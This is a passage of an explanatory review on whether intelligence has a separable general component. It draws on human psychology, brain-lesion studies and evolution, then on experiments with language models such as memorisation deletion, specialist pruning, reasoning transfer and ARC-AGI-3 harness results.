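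The match is looser in practice. Vocabulary tests measure knowledge that most people in a culture have a chance to learn, whereas many heuristics are specific to one profession. *Processes Underlying the Relation between Cognitive Ability and Curiosity with Academic Performance* explains that after secondary school, crystallised ability depends on the studies, work and hobbies each person chooses, so a single test for everyone will miss much of it. Fluid tests aren't a pure measure of general search either, since people can learn tricks for solving pattern puzzles.

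If investment theory is right, people with higher fluid ability should gain more knowledge over the following years. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) tested this against the rival theories in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*. They gave a vocabulary test and a pattern-reasoning test to 785 people aged 14 to 25, and retested 566 of them about a year and a half later. In their *g* model, a single changing ability caused both scores. In the investment model, reasoning affected later gains in vocabulary. In the mutualism model, each ability affected later gains in the other.

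Mutualism fitted the data best by a wide margin. People who began with better reasoning gained more vocabulary, as investment theory predicts, but people who began with a larger vocabulary also gained more in reasoning. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. Stored knowledge and general ability thus seem to improve each other. The main weakness is that the 2017 study used only one test for each ability, and a *g* estimated from two tests is a poor substitute for one estimated from eleven.

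Other results are less consistent. Scherrer and colleagues reviewed eight earlier studies. Most of those that tested whether fluid ability predicted gains in crystallised ability found that it did, but one found the opposite. In their own study of 341 German pupils, tested two times, one year apart, fluid ability did not significantly predict gains in crystallised ability. But pupils who said they enjoyed thinking hard gained more fluid ability.

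A year may be too short to detect an effect that builds up over a childhood. Investment also requires opportunities to learn. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* cites a suggestion by Kvist and Gustafsson that children from better-off families have more chances to turn fluid ability into knowledge. In a group with very unequal schooling, even a strong effect of fluid ability could be hard to detect.

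### Whether training one skill improves others

If practising a demanding activity strengthened a general ability, it should improve performance in unrelated fields. Psychologists call this *far transfer*. An example would be learning chess and becoming better at reading. *Near transfer* is improvement in a similar task, such as remembering letters better after practising with digits.

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) combined the results of experiments that taught children chess or music, or trained their *working memory*, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. The table gives the average benefit to mental abilities and school performance in standard deviations. A benefit of 0.34 would move a child from the middle of the group to above 63 per cent of it.

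| Training | All studies | Compared with children who did nothing extra | Compared with children who did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not reported | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last column is the fairest test because the comparison group also started a new activity. Children who start something new may try harder because they are excited or expect to improve, so both groups should get any such boost. Most of the benefit disappears in this comparison. By contrast, working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of comparison.

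In a later review, *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala (2022) combined 14 such analyses, covering nearly 22,000 people of all ages. These analyses also included video games and exercise games. The average far transfer was 0.12, but it fell to 0.00 after they corrected for unpublished results and kept only studies with an active comparison group.

Some researchers object to averaging over such different kinds of training, since one kind might work even if the others don't. Gobet and Sala reply that the differences between kinds are no larger than chance would produce. That is a good answer for working memory training, which has dozens of samples, but a weaker one for chess, where only three samples had an active comparison group.

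Schooling may be an exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each additional year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five IQ points. School lasts far longer than any training experiment and teaches many subjects, so the gain could come from a stronger general ability or from many separate skills that the tests use.

The lack of far transfer is good evidence that what people learn from practice is specialised. It is weaker evidence against a general ability, because an ability that training can't improve would give the same results. It is also a problem for mutualism, in which a gain in one ability should spread to others. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that weak links between a few abilities are enough to produce the correlations. If so, a short course in one skill would affect other abilities too little to detect.

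### Whether experts still use general ability

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on mental tests than people who don't play, according to Sala and Gobet. Since chess lessons seem to do little for other abilities, the more likely explanation is that people with high general ability tend to take up chess and keep playing.

In a 2016 meta-analysis of people who already play chess, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found that stronger players tended to have better fluid ability, knowledge, short-term memory and speed. The correlations were all around 0.25, so each ability accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in chess skill. The correlation with fluid ability was clearly weaker among players with official ratings than among unrated players, and weaker among adults than among children.

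These results fit the idea that people rely on general ability while they learn and on specialised knowledge afterwards. A simpler explanation is that people with low fluid ability tend to give up chess early. Fluid ability would then predict little among the rated players who remain, even if they all still use it. Similarly, height matters a great deal in basketball but is a poor guide to who is best in a professional team, because nearly everyone there is tall.

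Skill at some other games is more strongly related to fluid ability. *Exploring the relationship between video game expertise and fluid intelligence* reports a correlation of 0.44 between players' ranks and their scores on a pattern-reasoning test. Perhaps such games keep presenting situations that experience doesn't cover, though the players may also have practised less than rated chess players.

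A correlation can't settle whether experts use general ability, because it shows only whether differences in that ability go with differences in skill. If all masters searched equally well, the correlation would be zero even if they searched at every move. The study of four-in-a-row players measured search more directly and found that they looked further ahead as they improved. A useful next experiment would change a rule of chess and test whether fluid ability predicts which masters adapt fastest.

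### Brain damage and the multiple-demand network

Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes become more active when almost any task gets harder, whether it involves words, numbers or positions in space. John Duncan and colleagues call these regions the *multiple-demand network*. The network overlaps with the control regions that Chein and Schneider found to be most active early in learning. It is the best candidate for a general part in the brain, but a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

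Brain damage is a better test of which regions fluid ability depends on. In 2010 Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 people with injuries to limited areas of the cortex. They compared each person's fluid ability with an estimate of what it had been before the injury. The more of the multiple-demand network an injury had destroyed, the more fluid ability the person had lost. Damage outside the network did not predict a loss.

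A loss of this kind doesn't show by itself that fluid ability is separate from other abilities, because fluid tests may be harder, so that any damage affects them first. Researchers therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which one injury impairs ability A and spares ability B, and a different injury does the reverse. Difficulty can't explain both cases, since the tests for each ability would have to be harder than the tests for the other.

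Face recognition is a clear example. Some brain injuries cause face blindness but leave people able to recognise other objects. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man with the opposite problem, who recognised faces normally but often couldn't identify ordinary objects by sight.

For fluid ability and specialised abilities, the evidence comes from several groups of patients:

| Damage | What people lose | What they can keep |
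|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand network | Part of their fluid ability | Much of their vocabulary and general knowledge |
| Language regions | Much of their ability to speak or understand sentences | Arithmetic and some kinds of reasoning |
| Regions for recognising faces | The ability to recognise familiar people | Fluid ability and most object recognition |

In 2018 Woolgar and colleagues compared the first two kinds of damage. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid ability but not of verbal fluency, and damage to language regions predicted the reverse. They measured verbal fluency by how many words people could produce. This comes close to a double dissociation between a general ability and a specialised one, although it is a pattern across many patients, most of whom had partial losses.

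The results count against the view that intelligence consists only of separate narrow methods, because damage to one brain network affects reasoning about many kinds of material. They also count against a single algorithm that does everything, since people can lose language or face recognition and still reason well. But they don't show that there is only one general mechanism. The network covers several regions and could contain all the attention processes that process overlap theory proposes. David Plaut showed in 1995 that damaging different parts of a single artificial network could produce a double dissociation, so even a clear double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has two separate systems.

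How well either part works without the other is harder to establish. Some people with frontal-lobe injuries score well on standard intelligence tests but can't organise a simple shopping trip. They still have the knowledge but struggle to use it when they have several goals, so specialised knowledge may be much less useful without general control. No injury removes all of a person's specialised knowledge and leaves the general part intact. Someone who can't recognise faces, for example, still has a lifetime of other knowledge to reason with. Brain damage therefore can't show how large a problem the general part could solve by itself.

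### How general ability could have evolved

The general part might have evolved as an adaptation in itself or as a by-product of more specialised adaptations. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby identified a difficulty with the first possibility, as Koenigshofer (2017) describes in *General Intelligence*. Natural selection shapes a trait over many generations, and only if the conditions that make it useful keep recurring, but general intelligence seems most useful for problems that have not occurred before.

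Dan Chiappe and Kevin MacDonald nevertheless argue that general intelligence evolved as an adaptation to novelty and unpredictability. Satoshi Kanazawa makes a similar case but calls general intelligence a specialised adaptation for solving problems that evolution had not prepared people for. He argues, in effect, that floods, lightning fires and sudden food shortages might each be rare, but selection could favour an ability to deal with such surprises if there were enough of them and the consequences were serious.

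Koenigshofer considers this contradictory, because problems that happen "frequently enough" are no longer novel. In his view, new problems differ on the surface but share abstract relations that have always been part of the world. Similar things tend to behave alike, some events regularly occur together, and causes have effects. Selection could have produced a specialised mechanism for each of these relations. Together, the mechanisms would let people solve new problems, because almost every problem involves some of these relations.

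The charge of contradiction seems too strong, because a particular problem can be new even when meeting new problems is common. The immune system, for example, can make antibodies against a virus that no ancestor encountered, because it evolved under constant threat from unfamiliar infections. But it succeeds only because viruses have enough in common for one method to work against them, which supports Koenigshofer's point that selection needs some recurring structure.

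The two sides are closer than they first appear. A mechanism for working out causes is specialised in that it exploits one regularity, but it can help with hunting, cooking and repairing a car, so it is far more general than a rule for recognising faces. The two sides still disagree about whether the general part is one mechanism or several. If Koenigshofer is right, an injury might impair people's reasoning about causes in every field and leave their ability to see similarities intact. If damage always weakened both abilities together, even on tests matched for difficulty, a single mechanism would be more likely.

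## Can the general part be separated in trained models?

Researchers can try to isolate a general ability in a trained network, whereas brain damage can't isolate one from everything else a person knows. They can copy the network, delete part of the copy and give both versions the same tests. They can also extract a specialised model from a general one, or try to build the general part without most of the knowledge.

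### Deleting what few examples use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a way to delete much of a model's memorised text without first listing what it had memorised. Their method depends on how a model's loss, its prediction error, responds to small changes in its weights. A *direction* is a particular combination of changes to many weights at once. If a trained model's weights move a small distance d in some direction, the loss rises by roughly

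½ × curvature × d²

The model's recall of a passage it has memorised word for word is fragile, so at least one direction has a high curvature for that passage. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 2 for every passage. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 2. Averaging therefore makes the direction that supports the memorised passage look almost flat compared with the one that many passages share.

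The researchers applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each block of weights, they recorded the activations going in and how the loss would respond to changes in what came out.
2. They found the main patterns in both recordings and paired each input pattern with each output pattern. Every pair corresponds to one component of the weights, and its average curvature is approximately the product of the two patterns' strengths.
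3. They kept the most curved components until these held 60 per cent of the total curvature.
4. They set the other components to zero in three of the model's layers and tested it.

If the two input patterns have strengths 5 and 1 and the two output patterns have strengths 4 and 1, the products are 20, 5, 4 and 1. The first component, with a product of 20, holds two thirds of the total, so the method deletes the other three.

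| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could complete 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised passages exactly before the edit, and 3.4 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy on the quiz collection TriviaQA fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent when it answered from memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent when it could read a relevant article. The edit reduced recall of rare facts the most. The model could still name the largest cities of most countries it had known before, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent.

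In one school problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. We would expect this kind of mistake if the model does arithmetic with many partial rules, each useful for only some sums. But Merullo and colleagues caution that a rarely used direction might instead hold part of a precise and sophisticated method.

The scores for logical reasoning need careful interpretation. When the model judged whether arguments were valid, its accuracy fell from 54 to 52 per cent, which is 96 per cent of the original score. But guessing would give about 50 per cent, so the model started only about 4 points above chance and may have lost half of that margin. On true-or-false expressions, accuracy rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, but in the researchers' own example of an improvement, the edited model got the right answer by luck.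 It wrongly grouped the expression as something "and False", which is false whatever the first part is, and the correct answer happened to be false too. The model also evaluated the first part incorrectly.

The edit also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. It spares whatever components much of the text uses, and these presumably include grammar and common vocabulary as well as any method of reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that an edit can remove much of a model's recitation with little harm to several reasoning tasks, but it doesn't show that what remains is a general problem-solver.

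### Memories that depend on general steps

To show a double dissociation, researchers would also need an edit that damages reasoning and leaves memories intact. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, give reason to expect this to be difficult. They trained small transformers on four-digit addition and gave 5 per cent of the training sums a wrong answer. A network could reproduce these wrong answers only by memorising them.

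The networks learned to add first. At one stage they gave the correct answers even to the sums with wrong labels, although they had never seen those answers. They memorised the wrong labels later, but still did some of the addition when they recalled them. The researchers found that if the network had stopped one layer early, it would have given the correct first digit for about half of these sums and the memorised wrong digit for about a tenth. The final layer then replaced the correct digit with the memorised one.

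A second task tested whether the memories needed those general steps. The training text said, for example, that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a network has to identify Drew and then find Helen. If training had given the question a wrong answer, the network could in principle have connected the question directly to that answer and ignored Drew. But when the researchers removed the information about Drew from the activations, the network became much less likely to give the memorised wrong answer. (Correct answers to new questions suffered even more.)

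The parts that the network used for correct answers also appeared to be a subset of those it used for memorised ones. This is compatible with the curvature results. If memories use the general parts plus some extra ones, deleting the extra parts can remove the memories without damaging the general parts, but deleting the general parts will damage the memories too. Merullo and colleagues saw something like the first case in an image classifier that had memorised wrong labels for some of its training pictures. It labelled 10.5 per cent of these pictures correctly before their edit and 66.5 per cent afterwards.

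Du and colleagues used networks with only four or eight layers, each trained on a single task. The order of learning probably matters too. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained networks on clock-like addition, and these memorised their sums before they learned the general method, so the early memorisation can't have depended on that method.

In a larger model, memory and reasoning can mix within one chain of thought. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, studied a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model whose training text is public. For each token the model wrote, they compared the model's ranking of its 20 most likely choices with how often each choice followed the same preceding words in the training text. A close match suggests the model was continuing a familiar phrase. They also measured associations with the question and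 with earlier parts of the answer.

Familiar phrases were the strongest of these influences on up to 67 per cent of the wrong tokens. In one case the model was counting how often a fruit appeared in a list and wrote that it was "appearing 5 times", apparently because "appearing 5" is common in the training text. The method only finds correlations, so it can't prove that familiar phrases caused the mistakes.

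When Li and colleagues rewrote school mathematics problems with longer numbers, decimals or binary numbers, the model's accuracy fell from 82.0 to 25.6 per cent. Part of this drop must come from mistakes in the extra steps that longer numbers require. The rest suggests that the model's written reasoning depends more on familiar material than its scores on ordinary problems indicate.

### Whether the boundary stays in place

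Some researchers report that a single direction in a model's activations separates questions that call for reasoning from those that call for recall. One training method uses such a direction as a fixed guide during reinforcement learning, which assumes that the direction still separates the two kinds of question as the model changes.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. At each layer, Nabi subtracted the average activations for the factual questions from those for the mathematics problems. At the best layer, the resulting direction classified 99.75 per cent of the questions correctly.

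Nabi then repeated the procedure on a version of the model that had received reinforcement learning in mathematics. The new direction classified 99.5 per cent of examples correctly, but its average cosine similarity to the old one was only 0.453, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees. Anyone using the first direction to locate "reasoning" in the model might therefore have to find a new one after further training.

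The study is weak evidence about reasoning. A simple program that used only the words in the questions classified 96 per cent of them correctly, because mathematics problems and quiz questions use different vocabulary. The direction may therefore partly represent the topic. Nabi tested one small model and did not change its activations to see whether its answers changed. Under the three meanings of "separable", the result shows at most that two kinds of question are distinguishable inside the model.

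### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If a broad model is a collection of separate skills, an engineer should be able to keep one skill and remove the others. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied two obstacles to this in *On the creation of narrow AI*. A narrow skill may be hard to learn without broader training, and it may not be located in any one part of the model.

For the first, they trained small networks on strings of 0s and 1s. Each of four switches selected a different group of four digits, and the network had to output whether the selected digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. When all four switches were on, it had to do this for all 16 digits together. The table compares networks trained on both the single groups and the combined task with networks trained only on the combined task.

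| Training | Share of examples from the combined task | Networks that learned it within two billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single groups and combined task | One fifth | 27 of 40 |
| Combined task only | All | 0 of 40 |

A network that can already judge each group only has to combine four results, instead of discovering a pattern across 16 digits at once. The easier tasks work as a curriculum, as they did for DreamCoder and the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver. Michaud and colleagues call their task contrived and point out that developers can train many narrow systems on narrow data. A self-driving car, for instance, does not need training on a broad collection of text first.

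Even if a skill needs broad training, it might not need the other skills afterwards. To test this, the researchers trained networks on two unrelated families of these tasks and removed the neurons that mattered least to one family. In many cases, a little further training could restore much of the skill they wanted to keep, but it could also restore part of the one they wanted to remove. The results varied a great deal between networks. They improved when the researchers first trained the network with a penalty that pushes all the weights of an unneeded neuron to zero together, and the unwanted skill could then not be recovered.

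They also removed neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. Choosing the neurons at random worked about as well as choosing those that seemed least important for Python, once each version had some further training. So the model doesn't seem to have one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else. This doesn't contradict the curvature experiment, which deleted combinations of weights instead of whole neurons, because a skill can involve every neuron in a layer and still depend on only a few directions.

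For a given size and amount of further training data, the cut-down model did better than a small model trained from scratch or by distillation. The quickest way to get a specialist was therefore to cut down an existing generalist. The researchers did not test whether the Python model had lost its other skills, so it may be smaller than the original but not much narrower.

They point out that the prospects for such specialists depend on what general intelligence is. If a model's apparent generality comes from many task-specific parts, a specialist with the right parts should be as good as the whole model. If it comes from one algorithm, a strong specialist would have to keep most of that algorithm. The experiments so far don't show which is true, because telling whether the number of 1s is odd or even, or predicting the next piece of Python code, may not need whatever is most general in a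 large model.

### A small core without the facts

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla and a founding member of OpenAI, wants instead to keep only the general part. In a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible to gain ability. It would look up facts when needed.

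Karpathy explained the idea further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks that remembering so much hinders language models, while people memorise so poorly that they are forced to look for general patterns. He guesses that a billion parameters would be enough for a good core, and that in 20 years one could have a productive conversation with such a model. He thinks today's models need to be large because most internet text is rubbish and most of their capacity goes into compressing it. Patel suggested that the core might be far smaller than a billion parameters, since recent small models outperform much larger old ones.

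This is a prediction that nobody has demonstrated. Karpathy also concedes that the core would need some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason internally. He expects developers to distil the core from a larger model. If so, the core might work without a large store of knowledge, but producing it would still require a model that had one, much as filling in a pattern database requires a search.

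The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that the facts can be removed so easily. A model may know how to use a technique only because it remembers examples of it, so deleting the examples could delete the technique. He also cites a finding from Anthropic that larger models have more abstract concepts. A small model asked about dogs may represent only "dog", while a large one also represents "animal" or "pet". If good reasoning needs many such concepts, a small core may not have room for them. Zvi objects in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that a person who was just as clever but knew much less would in practice be rather dumb.

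There could still be a core despite these objections, but its size depends on where we draw the line between facts and concepts. The curvature experiment bears on Goedecke's first point. Deleting many facts left several kinds of reasoning largely unharmed, so those facts can't all have been essential. But the edit tended to spare common knowledge, which a technique is most likely to depend on.

### Learning to reason before learning facts

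A more radical plan is to avoid putting the facts into the model. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a model to reason by reinforcement learning from the start, as AlphaZero learned chess, instead of first training it to predict internet text. The paper argues that predicting text rewards any pattern that helps guess the next word, and that a model trained this way may settle into habits that later training can't undo.

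Han and colleagues suggest starting with artificial tasks that use a much smaller vocabulary, because an untrained model would almost never produce a correct answer in ordinary language. Ten symbols allow only 100,000 possible five-symbol answers, while a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10^23 answers of the same length. The vocabulary and difficulty would then grow until the model could move on to natural language. The reasoning part would process only a short stretch of text at a time and would learn to read from and write to a separate memory for facts.

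The researchers tested parts of the argument in small experiments. In Go on a 9×9 board, a program that learned only by reinforcement learning won 66 per cent of its games against one that had imitated human experts before reinforcement learning. Its win rate rose to 92 per cent when a stronger constraint kept the other program closer to its imitation of the experts. They acknowledge that without the constraint, and with unlimited training, the two programs could end up equally good.

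In another test, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters had to pick out the vector at right angles to a given one.

| Training | Accuracy on practice questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 88% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 94% | 93% |
| Imitating answers, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 80% |

The model trained to imitate answers stopped writing out its steps and did worse on new questions than before any extra training. This supports the claim that some training encourages memorising. But every version began as a language model already trained on text, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model could learn to reason before learning facts. Han and colleagues had not built such a model, and they name the choice of artificial tasks as an open problem. Skills learned on badly chosen tasks might not carry over to language at all.

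Han and colleagues also discuss the objection that knowledge and reasoning can't be separated. Someone who repeatedly faces the same problem will sensibly store the answer, so the result of reasoning becomes knowledge. They accept this and ask only that a system also be able to reason without relying on such stored associations.

Some models keep some facts outside the network. In 2021 DeepMind described RETRO, which looked up similar passages in a database of two trillion tokens as it wrote. With 7.5 billion parameters, it predicted text about as well as models some 25 times larger, though part of its advantage came from copying the passages it found. In 2025, Linxi Zhao and colleagues trained small models to look up facts in a database and did not train them to predict those facts. These models did about as well as considerably larger ones on standard tests. Both systems show that a model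 can store fewer facts in its weights. But both still learned from ordinary text, so they don't show how well a model could reason if it had never learned about the world.

### Whether mathematics training helps elsewhere

Training offers a different kind of evidence. If models have a general problem-solving part and mathematics training improves it, the models should also get better at tasks unrelated to mathematics.

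In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 open reasoning models with the models they were built from, on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as science and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. They measured transfer by dividing the relative gain on other tasks by the relative gain in mathematics. If a model's mathematics score rises from 50 to 60, a gain of 20 per cent, and its programming score rises from 40 to 42, a gain of 5 per cent, the transfer is 25 per cent.

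Most models that had improved at mathematics showed little transfer to other tasks. Their training method made a large difference, so Huan and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics in two ways. The model often got worse at other tasks after learning to imitate written solutions, but it improved at many of them after reinforcement learning on similar problems. Imitation also changed the model's internal activity and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did.

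This is more transfer than psychologists usually find in people, whose other abilities barely improve after chess lessons or memory training. Reinforcement learning may strengthen general habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach, that the model can use in any field. Or it may just make the model more likely to write a long chain of thought, which would help on many tasks even if the model was no better at each step.

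Transfer also seems to depend on what the model already knows. In June 2025 Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning in one field readily helped with mathematics, programming and science, which are common in training text. Performance on logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables improved substantially only when the model practised those tasks. If training had improved a fully general part, it should have helped with the puzzles too. This fits a model with some widely useful habits that work only where it also has enough specialised knowledge.

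### Common factors in benchmark scores

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. They found positive correlations between the tests, a strong general factor, and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. Larger models scored higher on both factors, with diminishing returns.

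The research organisation Epoch AI uses a similar idea to place models on a single scale, even when they have taken different tests. In simplified form, its Capabilities Index assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent, and one that is 20 points more capable should score 88 per cent. One number per model predicts a large share of the scores. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI also found a second dimension, on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out. Models high on this dimension were relatively good at long tasks that involve using tools and relatively weak at mathematics and interpreting images.

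A general factor is even harder to interpret in models than in people. Even if a model's knowledge of law were completely separate from its knowledge of chemistry, a model trained on ten times as much text would probably know more about both, so the two scores would rise together across models without any shared ability. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified versions of the same few base models, so 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 people would. The factor shows that models tend to improve in many fields at once. Experiments that train a model in one field and measure its performance in others are a better test of whether the fields share a mechanism.

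### ARC-AGI-3 and the program around the model

Some tests use unfamiliar problems to reduce the role of stored knowledge. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026 as the successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players must work out the controls and the goal by trying actions, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent at release, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July.

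In September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They came from different *harnesses*, the programs that pass each observation to the model, carry out its actions and manage what it can see of the game so far.

| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, designed to treat all developers' models alike | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context | 99.9% |

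The standard score is the fair one for comparing Astra with other models. It is strong evidence against the view that language models can respond only to situations they have memorised, because a player that can't work out new rules should do badly in these games. It is weaker evidence for a separate general component. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes account of prior knowledge and practice, and outsiders can't measure how much Astra's training had taught it about such games. The foundation doesn't claim that the result makes Astra an artificial general intelligence.

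Scores differed by 37 points between the harnesses even though the model was the same. Keeping a useful record of what has been tried is a general part of solving problems, and here some of that work took place outside the network. Engineers built this external part separately and can switch it off, so it is easier to isolate than anything researchers have found in the weights. However, it couldn't play any of the games by itself.
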